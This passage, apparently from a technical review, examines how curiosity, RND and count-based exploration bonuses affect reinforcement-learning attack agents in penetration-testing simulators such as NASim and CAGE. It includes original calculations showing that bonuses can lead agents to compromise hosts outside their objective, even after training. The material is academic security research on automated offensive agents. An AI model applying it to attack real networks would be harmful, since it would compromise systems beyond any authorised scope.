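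NASim also contains little for the filter to remove, because only the agent's own actions change any field during an attack. Simon and colleagues deliberately leave out any response by defenders. In a simulator with background traffic, or with administrators who repair machines during the attack, the filter could prevent the agent from earning a bonus for watching the traffic or repairs, but it would still keep the effects of the agent's exploits.

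### Exploits that fail by chance

Prediction-based bonuses have another weakness, known as the *noisy-television problem*. If a television switches to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button, no model can predict the next channel. The prediction error therefore stays high, and the agent can earn a bonus indefinitely by pressing the button.

Burda and colleagues built this thought experiment into a virtual maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a task reward only for reaching it. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, while those that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel. Learning became much slower, although in long runs the agents still sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

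The slowdown occurred both with features from an inverse model, as in the curiosity module, and with features from a fixed random network. The inverse model failed to prevent the slowdown because the channel changed only when the agent acted. The problem didn't appear in the games the researchers had tested, so they built an environment to demonstrate it.

An exploit that sometimes fails by chance works in much the same way. The agent decides when to try it, and a random draw decides the result. The following calculation is again original. Suppose an exploit succeeds with probability p, and let d be the distance between the features of the state after a success and those after a failure. A forward model trained to minimise its squared error will predict the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This prediction lies at a distance of (1 − p)d from success and pd from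 failure. The expected squared error is

p × (1 − p)²d² + (1 − p) × p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

The curiosity module multiplies the prediction error by its scaling factor, η/2. More training doesn't reduce the error, because the model already makes the best prediction it can from the state and the action.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, exploits succeed with probability 0.2, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the vulnerability. The table shows the squared error for each, as a multiple of d².

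| Probability of success | Error after a success | Error after a failure | Average per attempt | Average total until the first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The average bonus per attempt is highest near p = 0.5, where the outcome is least certain. The total bonus per host is (1 − p)d², which is highest for the least reliable exploits because they take more attempts.

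Unlike a television, a host can't supply this error indefinitely. Once the exploit succeeds, the host stays compromised, and if the result of repeating the exploit is predictable, the host yields no more of this error until the next episode. To collect more, the agent has to attack another host. Suppose every exploit in the example network succeeded with probability 0.6 and d were the same for every host. The stepping stone and the target host would then yield an average total of 0.8d² per episode, and the six unneeded hosts would yield another 2.4d². The unneeded hosts would yield more only because there are three times as many of them. Whether this delays the attack on the target host also depends on the bonus weight and the task reward.

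The same experiments assume that scans and privilege escalation never fail by chance. On a fixed network, a good enough forward model could eventually predict their results, leaving exploits as the only actions that earn a curiosity bonus. Zhou and colleagues report that their agents still reached a nearly optimal task reward on the 17-host network, so any remaining prediction error didn't prevent them from learning the task. They compared the agents by reward and number of steps, which doesn't show how much of the bonus came from chance failures.

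### Would RND or a deterministic simulator remove the error?

RND avoids this error because it measures how familiar the resulting state is instead of predicting what an exploit will do. If an exploit succeeds one time in five, 1,000 attempts from the same state produce about 200 successes and 800 failures, so both results become familiar. Count-based bonuses also avoid the error, since each outcome has its own count and both counts rise. In Burda and colleagues' maze, the version with random features used a forward model, not RND, to predict the result of each action, and the television slowed it down as well.

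Even without this error, RND gives bonuses for unneeded compromises, because the first compromise of each host produces an unfamiliar state. New combinations of compromised hosts may also produce unfamiliar states.

A simulator in which exploits never fail by chance would remove the error for the curiosity module as well, because p(1 − p) is zero when p is 0 or 1. Exploits in the example network already work this way. They can in NASim too, since each action's probability of success is a setting, and Schwartz's first version already allowed deterministic exploits. In *E-NASim*, Koo, Moon and colleagues (2026) go further and replace chance with explicit conditions. Each attack has requirements, such as a certain level of privilege, and a defined effect on the system if they are met. They aim to make experiments reproducible and closer to real attacks, but the change would also remove this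 source of prediction error.

Burda and colleagues point out that an environment can be completely deterministic and still unpredictable to an agent that sees only part of it. Suppose a simulator gives each host a new configuration in every episode, and half of the hosts run the software that a certain exploit targets. If the agent tries the exploit without scanning first, the forward model can predict the result no better than it could for a random exploit that succeeds half the time, and the expected error is 0.25d².

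If the agent scanned a host first and the forward model received the result, the exploit's outcome would be predictable. But the scan's result would then be the surprise, and the agent could earn that part of the bonus by scanning hosts without compromising them. A host's processes and value, however, become visible only once the agent has access. If these also vary between episodes, each compromise can reveal something the forward model could not have predicted, even though no exploit fails by chance.

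## Do bonuses make attack agents learn faster on large networks?

Exploration bonuses are meant to help an agent on a large network find a task reward it might otherwise never come across. To test whether they help, researchers need two otherwise identical agents, one with the bonus and one with a bonus weight of zero. They also need to train each agent several times, because two runs of the same algorithm can end very differently. In the studies of attack agents below, the researchers changed other parts of the agent at the same time, which makes the effect of the bonus hard to isolate.

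### Five changes to a deep Q-network

*Autonomous Penetration Testing Based on Improved Deep Q-Network* starts from a plain deep Q-network (DQN) and makes five changes to it. The name of the resulting agent, NDSPI-DQN, comes from their initials:

- Noisy nets add random noise to the network's weights, and training adjusts how much. The noise varies the agent's choices, so the agent no longer needs a fixed share of random actions.
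- A dueling network estimates the value of a state and, separately, how much better or worse than average each action is there. The agent can then learn that a state is good without trying every action in it.
- Soft Q-learning picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimates. Each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/σ). With σ = 1, two actions with estimates of 5 and 4 have probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent, whereas a plain DQN takes the first one except when it acts at random.
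- Prioritised replay changes how the agent learns from memory. A DQN stores its past steps and trains on random samples of them. With prioritised replay, it samples a step more often if the prediction error on that step was large.
- The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) adds a bonus for results that its forward model can't yet predict.

Noisy nets, soft Q-learning and the curiosity module all affect which actions the agent tries. Prioritised replay deals with sparse rewards by changing which past steps the agent learns from most. When an agent first compromises a target host by luck, its value estimates are far too low, so the prediction error is large and the algorithm replays that step often. The agent can therefore learn more from one lucky success than a plain DQN would.

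Zhou and colleagues add the curiosity bonus directly to the task reward. Their list of settings omits the scaling factor η, so the size of the bonus relative to the 100 points for a target host is unknown. The algorithm stores only the task reward of each step and calculates the bonus when it replays the step. If the forward model predicted an action's result poorly early in training but now predicts it well, replaying that action brings only a small bonus.

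On the 17-host network, they compared a plain DQN, NDSPI-DQN, and a version of NDSPI-DQN that chooses the host and the operation separately. They then tested the two NDSPI-DQN agents on larger networks. The table shows roughly how many episodes each agent needed before its total reward settled near the best possible value.

| Hosts | Plain DQN | NDSPI-DQN | NDSPI-DQN with separate choices |
|---|---|---|---|
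| 17 | Failed | 1,000 | 600 |
| 80 | Not tested | Faster than on 17 hosts | 200 |
| 120 | Not tested | Had difficulty converging | 300 |
| 150 | Not tested | Had difficulty converging | 400 |

Both improved agents learned faster on 80 hosts than on 17, which Zhou and colleagues put down to the honeypot in the smaller network.

Of these results, only the plain DQN's failure on 17 hosts could show a benefit from curiosity. But NDSPI-DQN differed from the plain DQN in five ways, and Zhou and colleagues didn't train NDSPI-DQN without the curiosity module or a plain DQN with only that module added. They also don't state how many times they trained each agent. All three agents used the same learning rate, discount factor and other basic settings, which may have suited some of them better than others.

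### Could the plain network have found the reward by chance?

A bonus should help most when random actions almost never lead to a reward. That was the case in Burda and colleagues' maze and Tang and colleagues' control tasks, where agents without a bonus never succeeded. If rewards were as hard to find by random actions in a 17-host network, curiosity would be a good explanation for NDSPI-DQN's success.

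NASim's benchmark figures for an agent that acts at random suggest it isn't. The calculation below is original and very rough. It assumes the agent is equally likely to reach the goal at every step, so the share of episodes in which it succeeds within 2,000 steps is 1 − exp(−2,000 / average steps).

| Hosts in the benchmark | Average steps to the goal | Estimated share of 2,000-step episodes that reach it |
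|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,371 | 77% |
| 38 | About 6,300 | 27% |
| 95 | 17,211 | 11% |

The true shares for the two larger networks are probably lower, because an attack has several stages and the agent can't complete them all in the first few steps. But the agent can earn some reward before it reaches the whole goal, since each target host carries its own reward.

Zhou and colleagues made their 17-host network by adding the honeypot to one of these benchmark networks. The honeypot would have ended many random attacks early, but an untrained agent should still have reached a target host occasionally. The plain DQN therefore probably found the reward but failed to learn enough from it. If so, prioritised replay could explain the improvement just as well as curiosity.

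Agents succeed by chance less often on larger networks, so a bonus can help more there. But Zhou and colleagues left the plain DQN out of their tests on these networks because it had done so badly on 17 hosts. Their experiments therefore include no agent without a bonus on the networks where a bonus would matter most.

### Choosing the host and the operation separately

A standard DQN has one output for every pair of host and operation. In the separated version, one set of outputs rates the hosts and another rates the operations. The agent picks one of each and combines them into an action. The network then needs far fewer outputs:

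| Hosts | Operations | Outputs for every pair | Outputs with separate choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 12 | 204 | 29 |
| 80 | 18 | 1,440 | 98 |
| 120 | 18 | 2,160 | 138 |
| 150 | 18 | 2,700 | 168 |

Choosing the host and the operation separately helps the agent learn faster from what it tries. It doesn't help an untrained agent find more, because picking a host at random and then an operation at random leaves every pair as likely as before. In 2,700 random steps on the 150-host network, a standard DQN tries each pair once on average, while the separated version gets 18 attempts for each host and 150 for each operation. When an exploit succeeds on one host, the separated version also raises its estimate of that exploit in general, which may help it on other hosts with the same software.

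Choosing the host and the exploit separately also has a drawback. If two attacks are equally good, one exploit on the first host and a different exploit on the second, an agent that makes the two choices independently will mismatch them half the time. On these networks, the advantage of separate choices evidently outweighed this drawback.

Both versions included the curiosity module, so it can't explain why one needed 600 episodes on 17 hosts and the other 1,000, or why only the separated version converged reliably on 120 and 150 hosts. At those larger sizes, the module wasn't enough to make the standard version converge reliably, even with the four other changes. The separated version may still have needed the bonus, because a smaller set of outputs is of little use until the agent finds a reward. Zhou and colleagues could have tested this by training that version without curiosity.

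### A second bonus and a penalty for repetition

Yang and Liu (2022), in *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing*, used random network distillation (RND) instead of the curiosity module. Their agent, CLAP, learns through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly rather than deriving it from estimated values. One network gives each action a probability. If an action does better than expected, training raises its probability, but PPO limits how much a single update can change the policy. A second network, the critic, estimates the return the agent can expect.

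CLAP also has a *coverage mask*, which discourages the agent from repeating itself. The algorithm counts how often the agent has taken each action in the current episode. An additional layer combines these counts with the output of the policy network to give the final probabilities. Yang and Liu compare the effect to the way a human tester concentrates on the part of a network that they have just discovered. During training, the algorithm also applies a penalty:

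penalty = Σ min(aᵢ, cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the number of times the agent has already taken action i. If aᵢ is the probability that it will take that action next, the formula adds up to the probability that its next action will be a repeat. A probability is never more than 1, and a count is either 0 or at least 1, so the smaller of the two is 0 for an action the agent hasn't tried and aᵢ for one it has. An agent that gives 70 per cent of its probability to actions it has already tried receives a penalty of 0.7.

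The mask is therefore a second incentive for novelty, and it would still push CLAP toward new actions if RND were removed. It works like a per-episode bonus, but applies to actions instead of states.

Some repeated actions are useful. An exploit that succeeds one time in five takes five attempts on average. The layer that applies the mask uses the agent's observation, so it could learn to allow another attempt after a chance failure, but Yang and Liu don't examine whether it does.

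CLAP was trained on NASim networks of 8, 16 and 23 hosts, all far smaller than the 80-host network in the earlier study. If every service has one exploit and every process has one form of privilege escalation, the three networks have 72, 192 and 322 possible actions. CLAP was compared with a plain DQN, a hierarchical DQN that divides the actions among several smaller agents, and the improved DQN developed by Zhou and colleagues.

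All the agents learned the best policy on the 8-host network. On 16 hosts, the plain DQN failed and the improved DQN became unstable. CLAP learned steadily, and its stability was most noticeable on the larger networks, but Yang and Liu report that the methods based on Q-learning converged faster. They claim reliability as CLAP's advantage, so these experiments provide little evidence that its bonus made it learn faster.

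The instability of the improved DQN is surprising because Zhou and colleagues, who also used NASim, had reported that it converged on networks of 17 hosts and that the separated version converged on as many as 150. Differences in the networks, settings or code could explain the different outcomes, but the contrast shows how much such results can depend on details other than the bonus. The improved DQN also had its own curiosity bonus, so comparing it with CLAP does not test the effect of having a bonus against having none.

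Yang and Liu ran another test on a modified version of CAGE, a simulator made for a series of competitions in automated network defence. An action in CAGE can specify both the source and the target of an attack, so the number of possible actions grows roughly with the square of the number of hosts. More actions became available as the attack progressed. The hierarchical DQN soon stopped improving at a mediocre attack, while CLAP went on to converge. Yang and Liu credit the coverage mask, but the two agents also differed in their learning algorithm and in the use of RND. They don't report results for CLAP without RND or without the mask.

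### Curiosity switched on and off

Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, changed only the bonus, but their agents defended a network instead of attacking it. The simulated company had 13 machines in three subnets, including an operational server that the attacker tried to disrupt. The defender could inspect machines, remove the attacker, restore machines to their original condition and set up decoys.

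Its task reward consisted entirely of penalties. The defender lost between 0.1 and 1 point when the attacker gained administrator access to a machine, 1 point whenever it restored a machine, and 10 points when the attacker disrupted the operational server. The two scripted attackers were B-line, which had the network's layout and headed almost straight for the server, and Meander, which explored each subnet thoroughly before moving on.

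Bates and colleagues started with the winning entry from the second CAGE competition, an agent that combined PPO with a fixed rule for choosing decoys. They retrained it because the organisers had since fixed two bugs in the simulator. They added a curiosity module, weighted the task reward at 0.9 and the bonus at 0.1, and kept the other settings the same. They trained each version from scratch 15 times against each attacker, for 75,000 episodes each time, and tested the trained agents in 1,000 episodes of each length. Scores closer to zero are better.

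| Attacker | Steps per episode | Average score without curiosity | Average score with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | 30 | −4.23 | −4.48 |
| B-line | 50 | −7.60 | −8.30 |
| B-line | 100 | −15.99 | −18.13 |
| Meander | 30 | −5.62 | −6.03 |
| Meander | 50 | −8.89 | −9.74 |
| Meander | 100 | −17.00 | −18.97 |

Curiosity made the average score between 6 and 13 per cent worse, and the agents didn't learn any faster. Their scores also varied more, with the standard deviation against B-line over 100 steps rising from 5.5 to 10.0.

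The bonus may have been too small to help. The curiosity module had a scaling factor of 0.01 and the bonus had a weight of 0.1, so a prediction error of 1 added at most 0.001 points to the reward. Bates and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a scaling factor of 1. The agent still didn't learn faster or finish with a better score, but this check was a single short training run.

Earlier studies of defenders had found large gains. According to Bates and colleagues, the team that won the first CAGE competition reported that curiosity improved its scores against B-line "by nearly double". In the second competition, the same team saw a significant improvement against B-line but none against Meander. Bates and colleagues suggest that the gain disappeared because the fixed rule for decoys had made thorough exploration less necessary, and because the bug fixes may have ruled out unusual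 strategies that relied on simulator errors. If they are right, some of the earlier gain came from weaknesses in the agents or the simulator that better engineering could remove.

Their other experiments show that learning can depend strongly on the size of the penalties, which has nothing to do with novelty. Multiplying every penalty by ten made the agent learn faster during the first 10,000 episodes against B-line, though it ended with about the same score. With every penalty divided by ten, it learned more slowly. Against Meander, the agent with the smaller penalties never caught up, and its average score over 100 steps was −43.70 instead of −17.00. This difference is much larger than any that curiosity made, in either direction.

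A bonus also changes the overall size of the reward and gives the agent a positive signal on steps that would otherwise earn nothing. Bates and colleagues tested a positive signal without novelty by giving the defender 0.1 points for every step that would normally have earned zero. Its average score against B-line over 100 steps was −15.46, slightly better than the −15.99 with the original reward, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. A similar control for attack agents would help show whether a gain came from rewarding novelty or from rewarding the agent more often.

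These results may not carry over to attackers. The defender can see all 13 machines from the start, and because the attacker comes to it, it receives penalties without having to explore. An attack agent has to search for its reward. A bonus may also reward a defender for the wrong things, because the states it sees least often could include those in which the attacker has got furthest. Bates and colleagues show that a bonus doesn't speed up learning in every security task, but they didn't test one where the reward was hard to find.

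### What attack agents achieve without a bonus

In NASimJax, the redesigned version of NASim, Simon and colleagues trained attack agents with no exploration bonus in the learning algorithm. The agents still earned some reward for exploring, because the task reward included 1 point for each newly discovered host, compared with 50 for a target host. Each episode used a different network, so the agent couldn't memorise a single route.

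Simon and colleagues compared PPO with PQN, a form of Q-learning that collects experience from many copies of the simulator at once. On networks of 16 and 26 hosts, the two algorithms solved a similar share of the test networks. On 40 hosts, after a billion training steps, PQN solved about 37 per cent and PPO about 15 per cent. The researchers say neither result amounts to a meaningful policy.

Differences in task difficulty could explain why the agents with a bonus appear far more efficient, even if the bonus had no effect. The separated version of NDSPI-DQN needed about 400 episodes on 150 hosts. At no more than 2,000 steps each, that is at most 800,000 steps, less than a thousandth of the training on 40 hosts. But it attacked the same network every time and had only two target hosts to find. The 40-host networks were new in each episode, and about 15 per cent of their hosts were targets,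 or six on average.

Simon and colleagues also reduced the need for exploration by preventing the agent from choosing actions against hosts that it hasn't discovered or can't reach, and from trying exploits that don't match a host's software. An agent that acts at random would waste many of its steps on such actions. The simulator is also up to 80 times faster than the original. Five training runs of 100 million steps each on 16-host networks took 57 minutes in total on one graphics card. At this speed, an agent that explores inefficiently can still find the reward often enough to learn.

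The choice of training networks also had a large effect. In one experiment, researchers trained agents on 26-host networks with many connections between subnets and tested them on networks with varying numbers of connections. An agent with a built-in memory solved about 19 per cent of the test networks when its training networks were drawn at random. The same kind of agent solved more than 90 per cent when trained with Prioritized Level Replay, a method that returns to networks where the agent still has the most to learn. With the same method, it solved about 72 per cent of densely connected 40-host networks.

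Agents trained on sparsely connected networks did best at 26 and 40 hosts, even when the test networks had more connections. Simon and colleagues attribute this to an unplanned curriculum. Some subnets can't be reached in a sparse network, so attacks are shorter and the agent earns its first rewards sooner. Training on sparse networks addresses the same problem as an exploration bonus, and it produced large gains without one.

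A second recent study includes a reward for new states but doesn't isolate its effect. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a simulated company network of 11 hosts, where the objective was to find a particular piece of data and send it out. They trained the agents on five versions of the network that differed only in their addresses, then tested them on a sixth.

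One of their agents, a variant of the DQN called a double DQN, receives an extra reward that they describe as intrinsic:

r = (task reward ± 50) / 10

The sign is positive if the action changed the state and negative otherwise. An ordinary action has a reward of −1, which becomes 4.9 if it changes the state and −5.1 if it doesn't. Achieving the objective has a reward of 100, which becomes about 15 by the same calculation. That is only about three times the reward for any other change.

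The state in this simulator lists everything the agent has discovered or taken control of, so a change in state usually means the agent has found or gained something new in that episode, whether or not the objective requires it. The reward stays the same size across episodes, so it behaves much like a per-episode bonus.

Ondřej and colleagues also trained a DQN for which they describe no such reward, but a difference between the two agents' results couldn't be traced to the bonus because the agents differ in other ways too. The double DQN uses a language model to turn a text description of the network into numbers, and it is given the complete list of actions from the start. The other agent uses twelve hand-made features and chooses only from the actions available at each step, after discarding redundant ones such as scans it has already carried out.

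The most successful agents on the unseen network had no bonus. They used a large language model, which Ondřej and colleagues didn't train on the task, to choose each action from a written description of the situation. The model already encodes the rule that an attacker should scan a subnet before exploiting a machine in it, so the agent doesn't have to discover this through thousands of random attempts. However, these agents need much more computation for each decision, and they sometimes got stuck repeating invalid actions. Their success shows that prior knowledge can replace much of the exploration that a bonus is meant to encourage, but it doesn't show that a reinforcement-learning agent could do without a bonus.

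### How much of the speed-up belongs to the bonus?

None of these experiments measures how much a bonus speeds up an attack agent's learning. Curiosity could account for most of NDSPI-DQN's improvement over the plain DQN, or for almost none of it. The further improvement came from choosing hosts and operations separately, not from a difference in the bonus, and that separation also made the largest networks manageable. CLAP showed no clear gain in speed.

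A bonus could still plausibly help on networks where an agent would almost never find a reward by chance, as in the maze and the control tasks. A fixed network of 16 or 17 hosts probably doesn't meet that condition, while one of 150 hosts with two targets comes closer. The result for defenders fits this pattern, since they didn't have to search for the reward.

A direct test would be to set the bonus weight to zero in the separated version of NDSPI-DQN and train it several times on networks of 17, 80, 120 and 150 hosts. If the agent needs curiosity to reach the reward, the version without the bonus should fall further behind as the network grows. If the two versions learn equally fast, any unneeded compromises the bonus causes bring no benefit. But if the agent can't learn at all without the bonus, some unneeded compromises during training may be acceptable.

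## When does a bonus make an unneeded compromise worthwhile?

If an agent already knows how to reach its target host, an unneeded compromise uses an extra action and delays the reward. An exploration bonus can outweigh that loss. The calculations below, which are original and not published results, show how large the bonus has to be in the example network.

### The price of a detour

Suppose the agent has taken the stepping stone A and can now reach the target host and the six unneeded hosts. Let V be the value of the target (100), c the cost of an action (1), γ the discount factor (0.99) and b the bonus for compromising one unneeded host. The agent's return from this point is

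target now: V − c

one unneeded host, then the target: b − c + γ(V − c)

The detour is better when

b > c + (1 − γ)(V − c)

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.01 × 99 = 1.99. About half of this is the action cost, and the rest is the loss from receiving the target's 99 points one step later. Each further detour adds the same action cost and another step of delay, so the threshold stays the same, and a bonus that makes one detour worthwhile makes all six worthwhile.

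The formula leaves out the bonus for the target host itself, which the detour also delays. Including a bonus of 10 on the target would raise the threshold only from 1.99 to 2.09. The formula also treats the current bonus as fixed, although a real bonus changes during training. It therefore gives the best choice at the current bonus, and a learning agent may take a long time to find that choice.

The threshold depends on the settings of the simulator and the learning algorithm:

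| Situation | Bonus that a detour must exceed |
|---|---|
| Example network | 1.99 |
| Each action costs 3 | 3.97 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 10.90 |
| Target host worth 1,000 | 10.99 |
| Target already taken, but the episode continues | 1.00 |

The last row applies to simulators such as NASimEmu, where the agent decides when to stop. Once the agent has taken the last target, a detour no longer delays anything.

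When the discount factor is low, a detour substantially reduces the agent's return only near the target. With a factor of 0.9 and 20 actions still to go, the target's reward is discounted so heavily that the bonus needed to make a detour worthwhile falls to about 1.5.

Bonuses in published studies differ greatly on this scale. The bonus in the main curiosity experiment by Bates and colleagues would be far too small to make a detour worthwhile in the example network. Ondřej and colleagues gave their double DQN 4.9 points for a change of state and about 15 for the objective. With those rewards, delaying the objective by one step to discover or take something new is worthwhile at any discount factor above about 0.67. This threshold is calculated from the reward formula and doesn't show what the trained agent did.

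### A fading bonus and a permanent one

Suppose the agent earns a lifelong bonus of 10/√n for the nth compromise of a host. The 25th compromise earns 2.00, just above the threshold, and the 26th earns 1.96, just below it. An agent that always made the best choice at the current bonuses would compromise all six unneeded hosts in each of its first 25 episodes, for 150 unneeded compromises. From the 26th episode on, it would go straight to the target. Counting the target's own bonus would make it stop compromising the unneeded hosts one episode earlier.

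The number of worthwhile compromises grows with the square of the bonus weight. With a bonus of 20/√n, detours continue up to the 101st compromise of each host. The weight in Strehl and Littman's proof is more than 100 times the largest reward and would keep detours worthwhile for about 25 million compromises of each host.

How long the bonus favors unneeded compromises also depends on what the algorithm counts. If it keeps one count for each state of the whole network, the same visits are spread over 64 states. Compromising all six hosts in a random order then beats the direct route for roughly 230 episodes instead of 25.

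A per-episode bonus never fades. If the agent earns 10 for each unneeded host in every episode, the best policy always takes all six before the target:

| | Direct route | All six unneeded hosts first |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts compromised | 2 | 8 |
| Total task reward, undiscounted | 98 | 92 |
| Task return, discounted | 97.0 | 85.5 |
| Task return plus bonuses for unneeded hosts | 97.0 | 143.4 |

The number of compromised hosts rises from two to eight, while the task return falls by only 12 per cent, or 6 per cent without discounting. It would be hard to tell from the score alone that the agent had broken into the entire network.

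This result assumes that the bonus return stops at the end of the episode. Suppose instead that it carries over into the next one, and that A and the target host also earn 10. The agent then earns a bonus of 10 on every step whichever route it takes, because finishing early gives it a fresh set of hosts sooner. The bonuses therefore don't affect the choice of route, and the task reward makes the direct one best. The same per-episode bonus can lead to eight compromises or two, depending on whether the bonus return carries over between episodes, which is unrelated to novelty.

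*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) describes the same difference more generally. A lifelong bonus produces a sequence of policies that visit different parts of the environment in turn, while a per-episode bonus favours a policy that tries to cover everything in each episode. On a network, covering everything means compromising every host within reach.

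### What remains after training

A bonus can cause unneeded compromises in three ways. While the bonus is high, the agent makes these detours during training. If training stops before the bonus has faded enough, the final policy may still include them. If the bonus never fades, further training only strengthens the agent's preference for them.

Compromising hosts outside the objective does no damage during training in a simulator, and it ends when training does. It may even be useful, since an agent that has not yet found the target has to try other hosts.

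Stopping early is a problem because the bonus may take longer to fade than the agent takes to learn the task. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that a policy trained on the combined reward remains biased as long as the bonus is above zero. They tested this on a 40-by-40 grid with one goal, and started each agent with 20 episodes of data from a skilled player. An agent without a bonus quickly learned the best route. An agent with a count-based bonus kept exploring, even though its data already showed where the goal was.

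In the example network, the detours should end after 25 compromises of each host, but a learning agent may continue them longer. Many algorithms calculate the bonus when the agent takes a step, store it with that step, and use this old, higher bonus when they later train on the step. If the agent in effect learned the average of all the bonuses it received for a host, that average would stay above 1.99 until the 87th compromise. Zhou and colleagues' method of recalculating the bonus avoids this problem.

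*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a bonus changes the reward function, so a bonus that never fades may bias the trained policy away from the optimal solution. It also gives a combined reward in which the bonus's weight shrinks over time. Shrinking the weight makes any such bias temporary, provided that training continues long enough after the weight has become small.

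Switching off the bonus at deployment doesn't remove a preference the agent has already learned. According to *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020), a bonus for reaching a new area persists in the estimate of Q, and changing the bonus weight affects only future rewards. With the per-episode bonus of 10, a fully trained agent that has just taken A has an estimate of about 146 for an unneeded host and 99 for the target. Setting the weight to zero changes neither estimate, so an agent that no longer learns will still choose the unneeded host.

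| Cause of the compromises | Bonus off, no further learning | Bonus on, learning continues on a live network |
|---|---|---|
| High bonus during training | They end with training | They start again on hosts that are new to the agent |
| Training stopped too early | They continue | They continue until the bonus has faded |
| Bonus that never fades | They continue | They continue indefinitely |

The most serious case is an agent that keeps learning on a live network. Even if it had stopped compromising unneeded hosts in the simulator, it would encounter new hosts on the live network. If it kept a separate count for each host, each of these real machines would again be worth compromising up to 25 times.

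The agent could also keep learning with the bonus switched off. The task reward would then favour the direct route and might eventually correct the policy. But the agent would have to learn that going straight to the target is worth 99, while compromising one unneeded host first is worth 97.01. A neural network's estimates can easily be wrong by more than this 2 per cent difference, and the agent would keep compromising unneeded hosts until it had learned to tell the two values apart.

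### Is the bias systematic?

A bias is systematic if it pushes the agent in the same direction in every training run, rather than causing occasional mistakes. The calculation gives good reason to expect a systematic bias here. Count-based and prediction-error bonuses are never negative, so they can only add to the reward for compromising an unneeded host. Compromising that host reduces the task reward by 1.99 points, which is small compared with the 100 points for the target. Most test networks also have far more unneeded hosts than target hosts.

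Not every additional reward has this effect. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, explain an exception that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Suppose each state s has a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent then gains reward when the potential rises and loses reward when it falls. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, these gains and losses add up to an amount that depends only on the starting state.

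In the example network, suppose the potential is 10 for each unneeded host the agent has taken. The first detour earns 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 points. When the agent then takes the target and the episode ends, the potential falls from 10 to 0 and the agent loses 10 points. This loss comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 9.9. The gain and loss cancel, and the detour still reduces the agent's task reward.

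Ordinary exploration bonuses aren't deducted later. Forbes and colleagues describe a simulated cyclist that earned a reward for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward on each approach without ever arriving. An agent on a network can't compromise the same host repeatedly, since the host stays compromised until the episode ends, but it can collect one bonus for each host.

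A per-episode bonus can interfere with an objective. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, a study of mazes and memory tasks, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to follow an invisible path on a grid. Stepping off the path sent the agent back to the start, so it had to remember which squares were safe. In one version, the agent also received a small reward for each step forward along the path. Adding E3B, a per-episode bonus, to this version lowered the success rate of four of the five types of agent with a memory, in one case from 75 to 61 per cent.

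The same agent's success rate hardly changed with NovelD, a bonus given only for an agent's first visit to a place in each episode, and another agent's rose from 67 to 82 per cent. The harm therefore depends on the type of bonus as well as the reward. The success rate alone can't show whether the drop came from disturbed learning or from a change in the best policy.

### Does the bonus fade soon enough?

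One reply is that a lifelong bonus eventually becomes too small to matter. In the example network, that happens after 25 episodes, and training usually lasts hundreds or thousands. On a fixed network, an agent trained for long enough with such a bonus should end up going straight to the target. An exploit that fails by chance can keep a curiosity bonus from fading, but count-based bonuses and RND don't have that problem.

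The reply is weaker when the network changes between episodes. Henaff and colleagues compared the two kinds of bonus in a game where the agent had to cross several rooms without touching walls of lava. The bonus counted the agent's positions on the map, and the table gives the average reward:

| Number of different maps | Lifelong bonus | Per-episode bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
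| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| New map in every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The lifelong bonus failed on changing maps because the agent had used up the bonus for a position before a later map placed the goal there. Researchers who want their agents to handle unfamiliar networks now vary the network between episodes, as in NASimEmu and NASimJax. If the map results carry over to networks, these researchers have a reason to choose a per-episode bonus, which doesn't fade.

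Henaff and colleagues also multiplied the two bonuses, and the product did well both on new maps and in a fixed environment. Unlike the product in Never Give Up, theirs has no lower limit on the lifelong factor, so the bonus can fade. In the example network, it would behave like the lifelong bonus, because the agent can earn it only once per host in each episode anyway.

### Can action costs prevent detours?

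Action costs discourage detours, and a designer can raise them. If every action in the example network cost 10 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 10.9, and the per-episode bonus of 10 would no longer justify a detour. But the higher costs would also apply to the actions the agent needs and to every failed attempt during training.

In another version of Malegaonkar and colleagues' invisible-path task, each step off the path carried a penalty of 1/128 of the reward for success. An agent that knew the path would never incur this penalty, so it did not change the best policy. Yet without a bonus, every type of agent ended with a success rate of zero, because the agents had learned to stay on squares they knew were safe until time ran out.

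Adding either bonus ended the deadlock, and two types of agent then succeeded in 55 to 59 per cent of episodes. E3B's bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty per step, while NovelD's averaged only 0.3 times the penalty and worked about as well. A bonus may therefore be useful even when it is smaller than the penalty for a detour. However, NovelD concentrates its bonus on a few steps, so individual bonuses could have been larger than the penalty.

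The same penalty did not cause this harm in a second task, where the agent had nowhere to wait without a cost. NASim assigns a cost to every action, so an agent can't avoid costs by waiting. But if the agent can end the attack at any time, as in NASimEmu, it may learn to give up immediately, and high action costs would make that more likely.

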